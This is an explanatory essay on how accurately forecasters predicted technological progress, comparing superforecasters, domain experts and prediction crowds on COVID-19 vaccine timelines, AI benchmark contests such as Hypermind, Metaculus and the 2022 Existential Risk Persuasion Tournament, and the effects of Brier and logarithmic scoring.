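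Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that studies of past forecasts offer few useful lessons. Old forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and the facts needed to check the precise ones can be hard to find. The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so their success rate doesn't show how well calibrated they were. For example, experts whose forecasts came true 16% of the time would be well calibrated if they had given each event a 16% chance, but badly overconfident if they had been nearly certain.

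In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel of technologists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, far fewer than "very likely" implies. But about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady trends in computing capability and cost that forecasters could already build on in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data.

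A general belief in exponential progress is no substitute for a measured trend. The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku, who had relied partly on exponential progress in computing and biotechnology, 3% for accuracy. Military forecasters did better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked several authors' predictions from the 1990s about 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high".

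In Mullins's results, the success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. Accuracy presumably falls as forecasters look further ahead, but the scoring rule probably hides the decline, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, studied how accuracy declines over longer periods, using forecasts that included probabilities. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances of nuclear proliferation and of changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on proliferation but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster. This suggests that knowledge of a subject can help more than general forecasting skill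 over long periods, at least on some questions. But the generalists were not superforecasters, and borders and nuclear arsenals change much more slowly than computers do.

### Superforecasters and the COVID-19 vaccines

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's research project, asked superforecasters when a COVID-19 vaccine would be widely available. On 18 May 2020 they gave a 51% chance that it would take until April 2022 or later, according to BloombergQuint's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*. A week later they were more hopeful, but still gave only a 9% chance of wide availability before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020).

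US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020. Whether the 9% forecast was wrong depends on what "widely available" means. Americans had received about 150 million doses by the end of March 2021, but some states did not open vaccination to all adults until 19 April. Judged by doses, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.83, close to the worst possible, but judged by eligibility it was technically right, by less than three weeks. The forecast of 18 May was much too slow on either reading, because it put more than half its probability on dates at least eleven months too late.

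By August, the superforecasters had raised their probability of broad vaccine availability by the end of March from 10% to nearly 40%, according to International Business Times' *Markets May Be Underestimating Likelihood Of Early Emergence Of COVID-19 Vaccine*. In early 2021, after regulators had authorised a vaccine, Good Judgment listed a 34% chance that the United States would distribute enough doses for 100 million people by the same date.

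Vaccine experts also underestimated how soon COVID-19 vaccines would be available. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 28 experts with a median of 25 years' experience. According to Carnegie Mellon University, their average best guess for when the general public in the United States or Canada could get a vaccine was September or October 2021. Even their average estimate of the soonest possible date was June 2021, about two months after every American adult had become eligible.

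Crowds and markets made similar errors. On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, the median prediction for when 10 million people would have received a vaccine was September 2021. According to Metaculus, it happened by 30 January. Kahn (2020) reported in *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* that in July 2020 traders on the Hypermind prediction market put the chance of US approval that year at less than one in three. Kahn suggested that the market was probably wiser than the asset manager Pictet, but Pictet's forecast of an 80% chance of a vaccine by the end of the year turned out to be closer.

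In a small study, *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu asked ten experts and eleven generalists the same questions about COVID-19 vaccines. The generalists ranked in the top 1% of Metaculus forecasters on the site's points system, which differs from the test used to select superforecasters. In June 2020 the combined forecast was that US or European regulators would approve a vaccine around May 2021. By September, when the question was about emergency authorisation in the United States, the forecast had moved to January, within weeks of the actual date. The participants also underestimated efficacy. In August their median forecast for a vaccine with emergency authorisation was 50%, and the first one achieved 95%.

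Only six of the study's 26 questions could be scored. The generalists had better scores on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experts' combined forecast was more accurate on both questions about when approval would come. This is too little data to say which group better judged how fast the technology would progress.

Past vaccine timelines were a poor guide to COVID-19 vaccines. A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop, and even the fast-tracked first Ebola vaccine took five, according to *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that their forecasters relied too much on such cases. Kane and colleagues had warned in 2020 that past timelines might mislead because the research effort was unprecedented. But nobody in these groups just repeated the base rate, which would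 have pointed to about 2030. They started from it, or something like it, and moved most of the way towards the actual date.

Some people made better forecasts early on. A forecaster writing for UnHerd recalls telling friends in May 2020 that regulators would most likely authorise vaccines by the end of the year, and argues that there were already good reasons to think so. Accounts like this are weak evidence, because people who guessed wrong seldom write about it. The *Expert Opinions* survey is stronger evidence. In May 2020, most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. They were right, although 18 months left a lot of room for error.

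All these forecasts depended on the same few clinical trials. If the leading vaccines had failed, the forecasters who expected slower progress would have looked right, so the episode is little more than one observation about any group's judgement.

Superforecasters did well on other pandemic questions. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews nine forecasts about the return to normal life, including when Disney World and New York's schools would reopen. Eight scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. However, the company was evaluating its own product, and it chose the nine from more than 40 questions it had asked about the pandemic. None of the nine was about vaccines or treatments, although the full set covered both.

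The answers to the nine questions mostly depended on what governments, businesses and sports leagues would decide over the following few months, and none of the questions was about how fast a technology would improve. For example, the superforecasters correctly reasoned that the money at stake would bring baseball back in the summer of 2020. In *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020), Marc Koehler, a vice president of Good Judgment, said that human forecasters excel when the outcome depends on people's choices and on government policy. In the same article, the superforecaster Steve Roth expected a vaccine in mid-2021 and doubted the claim by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, that there was a good chance of one by the end of 2020.

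## Contests to predict AI benchmark scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started one of the first contests that scored forecasts of AI progress, using the forecasting platform Hypermind. Unlike most of the pandemic questions, its questions depended on how fast a technology would improve. Participants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could also check whether the results fell within the range they considered likely.

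Two other questions were about the computing power used in AI experiments. Each of the six questions had a prize fund of $5,000, split across the four deadlines. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was only about $20 per benchmark per year.

Hypermind let anyone enter the contest, and nobody had selected the participants for top accuracy in past tournaments. They had small financial incentives, and some may have been superforecasters, although Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, and Steinhardt have both used that term for the participants in general.

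### The four benchmarks

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, the hardest of the four benchmarks, which contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In one, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles that can be chosen from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). The problems are not multiple choice, so guessing rarely helps. The best AI model solved 6.9% of the test problems. The researchers also gave 20 problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. Their scores ranged from 40%, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

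Hendrycks and colleagues gave forecasters a reason to expect slow progress. Accuracy rose only slightly as models gained more *parameters*, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. If that trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3, the largest model they tested. They concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. A forecaster who extrapolated this particular trend would have predicted almost no change by 2022.

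The second benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores about 25%, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and experts in each subject would score about 90%. The other two benchmarks test computer vision. In Something Something v2, systems identify what is happening in short videos. The last benchmark uses a set of small images called CIFAR-10 to measure *adversarial robustness*, which is how often a system still classifies an image correctly after someone has altered it slightly to fool the system.

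### The first-year results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The results for the two language-model benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were above the crowd's 90% intervals, the ranges that should have contained the result nine times out of ten. Both vision results fell inside the intervals, and progress on robustness was slower than the crowd had expected. The two large errors are not independent evidence, because a better language model usually scores higher on both MATH and MMLU.

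The crowd forecast steady progress on MATH, with scores of about 13%, 21%, 31% and 52% at the four deadlines. This meant that the odds of solving a problem would roughly double each year. Steinhardt thought this was too fast, and was not sure that his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. The actual score in 2022 almost matched the crowd's forecast for 2025.

The size of the first-year error depended partly on luck. According to Cotra, Google published the record result on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published two days later. But the crowd's original forecasts for later years would still have been much too low. The forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the best score was 69.6%.

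Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, so some appeared more certain than they were. One participant, Eli Lifland, estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. But he thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

Low pay doesn't fully explain the error either. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the score on MATH in 2026. They used different software that did not restrict their distributions. The score reached in June 2022 was around their 75th percentile for 2026, so they too would have thought it very unlikely to be reached by 2022.

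### How Minerva reached 50%

The record came from Minerva, a Google language model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers further trained an existing model, PaLM, on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas on those pages intact, whereas earlier methods of collecting web text had often removed them.

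The researchers then showed Minerva four solved problems and had it write out its reasoning step by step before answering, a technique called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Finally, the largest version of Minerva attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers counted only its most common answer. This majority vote works because a model's wrong answers usually differ from one another. If the model solves a problem in 35% of attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right answer will almost always win the vote.

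The table shows scores on MATH for three sizes of model.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

PaLM scored only 8.8% even with 540 billion parameters, so Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger models alone would not be enough. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher. For the largest Minerva, the additional training added about 25 percentage points and the vote about 17. The advance Hendrycks and colleagues had thought necessary was a combination of fairly simple changes, and it came within 16 months.

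Forecasters could have anticipated only some of this in August 2021. The papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting both date from 2022. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. But they had also found that training on mathematics let a small model match one 130 times larger, which was evidence that better training data could help a great deal.

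Progress on other benchmarks also showed that scores could rise quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. One of Steinhardt's readers suggested using such cases as a base rate and argued, while admitting the benefit of hindsight, that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance. A forecaster who used new benchmarks as the reference class would probably have given a much wider range than one who looked only at the short history of MATH.

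### The second year

By July 2022, forecasters knew about both surprises. Hypermind participants made new predictions for June 2023, and Metaculus put the same questions to its users. Steinhardt also entered the competition and published his predictions and reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The table gives the median forecasts in July 2022.

| Benchmark | Hypermind | Metaculus | Steinhardt | Result |
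|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 74% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | about 82% | 82% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again much too low. A simple calculation in Steinhardt's post shows why it already looked low at the time. The best overall score was 67.5%, by a model called Chinchilla. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, Chinchilla scored 54.9% and Minerva scored 75.0%. Combining the two models' strengths would add

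(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points,

for a total of 74.2%. Hypermind's median for a year later was lower than this. Steinhardt gave only a 65% chance that someone would build such a combined model within the year, but also expected other improvements. The score had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and Steinhardt assumed it would keep rising at three quarters of that rate, which gave about 78%. Adding this gain to the combined score instead gave 85%.

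For MATH, Steinhardt used a trend and a list of possible improvements. The score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that rate would bring it to 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the earlier rate and got 71%. The list included better ways of choosing among a model's answers and more training on mathematics. Together, the listed improvements suggested a gain of about 21 points if a large organisation tried, which also gave 71%. Steinhardt then raised the forecast to 73%, partly because the Metaculus crowd expected a higher score.

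*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) places the results at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. Both results came from OpenAI's GPT-4 or a version of it with extra training on mathematics. Hypermind's range for MATH included the result and was narrower than Steinhardt's, so he judged it the better forecast on that benchmark. But the MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's range. Over the two years, three of the four results on language benchmarks were well above what Hypermind's forecasters had considered likely.

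Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the XPT superforecasters, and Hypermind. The rankings of the two XPT groups were provisional. Their forecasts were for 2024, which was still in the future, so Steinhardt judged them against newer Metaculus predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that both groups had indeed underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

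The top and bottom of the ranking depend on only two results. Steinhardt graded his own forecasts, though he had published them in advance. Not all Metaculus users were superforecasters, so their success shows that a crowd of mostly generalists could predict these scores well in 2022, after seeing the errors in the 2021 forecasts. Hypermind participants had seen the same errors and had another month to forecast, but they still underestimated the MMLU score.

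### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Results from a larger set of questions were more mixed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, which also funded Steinhardt's contest, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023.

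For each question, Prieto calculated how much of the forecast's probability lay below the actual result, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. They were spread evenly across all the questions combined, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though chance could explain this.

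The result was better than the forecast's 75th percentile on 15 of the 32 benchmark questions, compared with the eight expected from an unbiased forecast. Most of these errors were much smaller than the one on MATH. For example, the best score on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, was 88.3% in January 2022, and the median forecast was 86.9%.

Forecasters overestimated some of the other quantities by extrapolating trends. They predicted about 21,100 new papers on language processing between February 2021 and February 2023, but researchers posted about 17,200. According to the notes accompanying the analysis, forecasters had expected exponential growth to continue. They also predicted that the best graphics chips would deliver about 69 units of performance per dollar in January 2022. The actual figure was 23, after shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed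 prices up.

These results could mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto considers this interpretation but doubts that all the measures are relevant. Some questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of papers posted in six months, may depend on conference deadlines. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) criticises the tournament instead for not tying its questions to specific decisions.

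Forecasts in the tournament were not very informative, despite its prize money. They were scored on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and a forecast that assigns equal probability to every value in the allowed range scores zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, though about 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

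### Forecasts that drift toward the current score

Several of Prieto's notes on the biggest errors describe the same pattern. As months passed without a new record, forecasters moved their predictions toward the current best score and became more certain of them. Then someone published a better result after the question had closed to new forecasts but before its deadline.

For one question, forecasters predicted the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. When forecasting closed about four months earlier, the crowd expected almost no change and put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6. About a month after forecasting closed, a new paper beat the record, and the final result was 58.7. On PASCAL-Context, where systems label the different parts of an image, the crowd put half its probability between 58.9 and 59.0, and the result was 60.5. Neither increase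 was surprising given the trend over several years. The crowd's forecast for a combined index of image-recognition scores started close to the eventual result and then fell.

Some drift is reasonable, since less remaining time means fewer chances for a new record. Suppose researchers set a record every six months on average, at random times. The chance of at least one new record in the next *t* months is

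1 − *e*^(−*t*/6),

which is about 49% for four months and 15% for one month. A forecaster should therefore move toward the current score as the deadline approaches, but shouldn't be nearly certain of it with four months left. A quiet period is only weak evidence that progress has stopped, because researchers publish new results at irregular intervals.

Progress stopped on some benchmarks. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, was 90.94% in both June 2021 and February 2023. The crowd had expected it to reach about 91.9% by then. Scores on SQuAD 2.0 already had little room to improve, while scores on MATH had a great deal.

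Hypermind may have lowered forecasts by plotting the current scores beside the questions. Someone who had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT guessed this in a comment on Steinhardt's second-year review, but no one tested it by hiding the scores from some participants.

### Metaculus's overall record on AI

Metaculus reviewed its accuracy on AI questions in 2023, after a critic had called its forecasts on them close to chance. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It scored both the community prediction, which is a median of users' forecasts, and the Metaculus prediction, which weights and adjusts those forecasts much as the Good Judgment Project did.

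The score for each numerical question is the average Brier score over a large set of yes-or-no questions about whether the result would be at most a given value. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Both forecasts clearly beat an uninformed guess, especially on the numerical questions. But the review included questions on AI laws, company funding and export bans, so it can't show how well users predict technical progress in particular. According to Prieto, the site was less accurate on AI than its average across all subjects.

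Always answering 50% is also an easy standard to beat on yes-or-no questions when most of the events don't happen. In an earlier analysis of Metaculus, from July 2021, 11 of 41 possible AI developments had occurred by their deadlines. Someone who gave each a 27% chance would have had an average Brier score of about 0.20, the same as the community's. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, and the community had expected about 17 to occur.

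## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT tests superforecasters on AI more directly than the Hypermind and Metaculus contests, because its organisers recruited people who had earned the title in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* These superforecasters answered the same questions as a group of domain experts, and enough of the outcomes are now public to compare the two groups.

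### The participants

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The questions were about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some early posts reverse these two figures, but Hadshar also reports that 88 superforecasters answered a question about AI catastrophe, so the superforecasters must have been the larger group.

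Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also much more likely to drop out (51%, against 19% of superforecasters). These details are from the full report, as cited in readers' comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

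About 30 AI specialists forecast the risk of AI catastrophe, but some questions about when advanced AI would arrive got only five to nine answers from them. With so few answers, one changed forecast can move the median a long way. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. So the "domain experts" on AI were better informed than most people, but not necessarily the researchers building the systems.

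### Four stages of forecasting

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Participants could not update their forecasts after the fourth and final stage ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

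The tournament had 59 numbered questions. FRI counts 172 in its later analysis, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, advertised questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty or more years ahead.

The long time spans made it hard to reward accuracy, since nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such subjects badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions about years after 2030, FRI therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts, and earn more the closer they come. This rewards participants for knowing what the group thinks, which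 helps only if the group is roughly right.

FRI promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the outcomes were known. Forecasters therefore had an incentive to predict the 2024 benchmark results accurately, so reciprocal scoring can't explain their errors on those questions.

Participants wrote explanations of their forecasts, and FRI also offered bonuses for explanations that improved other people's accuracy. The organisers hoped that experts would supply knowledge and superforecasters judgement, and that the two groups would converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where embarrassing feedback was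 unlikely.

The format may have contributed. One participant, in a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users, recalled waiting more than a week for replies. McCluskey thought the debate was spread too thinly, since the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. But more time might not have helped. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, describes a later project in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the risks of AI. They came to understand one another's arguments, but their views still hardly converged.

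### Forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI scored them that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the resolved questions were about what AI systems could do. Three of these were about performance on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which is a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students.

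The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50%, as with the percentages that Prieto calculated for the Metaculus tournament, so the figures shouldn't be read like forecasts of a yes-or-no event. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is therefore almost perfect, and their 21.4% and 25% are errors of a fairly common size. The superforecasters' figure for MMLU was 7.2%, and a calibrated forecaster would get a figure that low on about one question in 14.

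The measure also favours whichever group expects higher scores, since that group will always give a larger probability to "at least this high". The comparison is still fair here because all the benchmark figures are below 50%. Both groups' medians were therefore too low, and the experts' were closer.

The XPT superforecasters were too cautious, but they gave each of the three benchmark results more than a 5% chance, so none was above their 95th percentile. The MATH and MMLU results had been above the 95th percentile of Hypermind's first-year forecasts.

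Superforecasters seem to have underestimated how much companies would spend on AI as well as how well the systems would perform. Their median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak.

### How the MATH forecast changed between stages

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, meaning they were almost certain the score would be no higher. Most of them submitted this forecast around July 2022, and Google had announced Minerva's score of 50.3% at the end of June. Their 95th percentile therefore allowed for less than five more points of progress in about two years.

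The most likely explanation is that many of them hadn't heard of Minerva. Someone starting from the previous record of 6.9% would consider 55% a generous upper limit. Steinhardt, who compared the two stages in 2023, suggested that some participants had run out of time, and that the experts may have done better at first simply because they knew about the new result. If so, the first-stage error arose partly because forecasters didn't look up the current score. But the superforecasters also gave little chance to a jump that had already happened.

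By October the superforecasters had raised their forecast substantially. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave about a 25% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' new 95th percentile. That percentile must have been above 69.6%, because the best score had already reached that level and could not fall. The experts' final median was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. One participant cited the first-year results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

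Superforecasters therefore changed their minds quickly when they saw a published score, though months of argument about AI risk had little effect on them. Their final forecast corrected for the progress they had missed but still underestimated further progress, giving the eventual result only a 9.3% chance.

During the tournament, one participant already knew GPT-4's MMLU score, months before OpenAI published it, and declined to answer the MMLU question for that reason. Forecasters relying on public information could not have known that a system had already beaten the July 2022 record by nearly 19 points, but they could have allowed for the fact that laboratories' unpublished systems are usually ahead of their published ones.

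### Two ways to score the Olympiad forecast

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published shortly before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, noted that no AI system had yet achieved a gold-medal score. AI systems did so that month. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and domain experts had given it an 8.6% chance.

On the scale from 0 to 1, their Brier scores are:

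superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955

experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835.

Both scores are close to the worst possible. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* uses 0.086 as a score for superforecasters. At that rate, the Olympiad question added as much to the superforecasters' total error as eleven typical questions would.

A common alternative is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is again better:

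superforecasters: −ln(0.023) ≈ 3.77

experts: −ln(0.086) ≈ 2.45.

Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 under the logarithmic rule. The superforecasters' penalty is about 14% larger than the experts' under the Brier rule and 54% larger under the logarithmic rule.

This is because the Brier score depends on the difference between probabilities, and the logarithmic score depends on their ratio. In percentage points, 2.3 and 8.6 are close together, and both are far from 100. But 8.6 is 3.7 times 2.3, and the logarithmic gap is the log of that ratio, about 1.32. Halving a probability always adds 0.69 to the logarithmic penalty, whether the forecaster goes from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%. The first change adds 0.31 to the Brier score, and the second adds only 0.02. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

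Suppose both groups also forecast an ordinary event that later happened, and the experts gave it a 50% chance. Under the Brier rule, the superforecasters could close the gap in scores by giving it a 64% chance. Under the logarithmic rule, even a forecast of 100% would not be enough, and they would need to give 100% on two such questions.

If no AI system had won gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored better under both rules, by 0.007 (Brier) or 0.067 (logarithmic). These gains are small because giving a slightly lower probability to an already unlikely event improves a forecaster's score only slightly when the event doesn't happen. Superforecasters would need about 17 similar questions on which the event didn't happen to recover the Brier loss, and about 20 to recover the logarithmic one.

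Before the outcome was known, the superforecasters' 2.3% had the better expected Brier score if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 4.8%. The two rules therefore nearly agree on which group had the better expected score, but they give different weight to a surprise when scores are averaged across questions.

The more useful rule depends on how someone will use the forecasts. A person who only wants to know whether gold is likely would act the same way on 2.3% as on 8.6%, but an insurer would charge almost four times as much for cover at the higher figure. The XPT was mainly about rare catastrophes, where a fourfold difference in probability could affect whether a precaution is worth taking.

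### Where both groups expected too much

Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green energy, which suggests that they did not underestimate technology in general. The table gives their median forecasts for 2024.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

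The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture was 32 times the actual figure, and the experts' was 60 times. These errors are proportionally much larger than any on the AI benchmarks, but a benchmark forecast can't be off by a factor of 60 when the maximum score is 100% and the best system already scores above 50%.

On both of these questions, as on the four AI ones, superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. Their caution made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate about AI. This fits the idea that superforecasters expect slow change in any technology, and that their accuracy depends on how fast it moves, better than the idea that they were biased against AI in particular. But two green-technology questions are too few to settle the matter, and unlike benchmark scores, both depended partly on whether companies would build expensive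 plants on schedule.

Raising all of the superforecasters' forecasts would not have improved them all. An adjustment large enough to fix the MATH and MMLU forecasts would have made those for hydrogen and carbon capture worse.

### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

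The experts' advantage on AI disappeared in the average because the four AI results are only about a tenth of the total. If superforecasters had been worse by 0.12 on each of them, as they were on the Olympiad under the Brier rule, this would have worsened their average over 38 questions by only 0.013. A small lead on the other 34 questions would cancel that. Equal accuracy overall is therefore good evidence that neither group was generally better in 2022, but it doesn't help much in deciding which group to trust on AI.

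Individual participants also failed to beat either the no-change forecast or a simple extension of the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

The no-change rule has an advantage on unlikely events that owes little to insight. If ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. When none happens, the no-change rule, which gives each event a 0% chance, gets a perfect score and beats a forecaster who correctly says 3% every time. Over many such sets, the forecaster has the better average score, but only barely under the Brier rule (0.0291 per question, against 0.0300). Under the logarithmic rule, a single event would give the no-change forecast an infinitely bad score. Losing to the no-change rule on 38 questions is therefore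 a poor sign, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters' probabilities were worse than useless.

The no-change forecast must also have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose much faster than participants expected, so its strong overall result came from the other questions. An average across nuclear weapons, climate and AI is therefore not a reliable guide to which forecasting method to use for AI.

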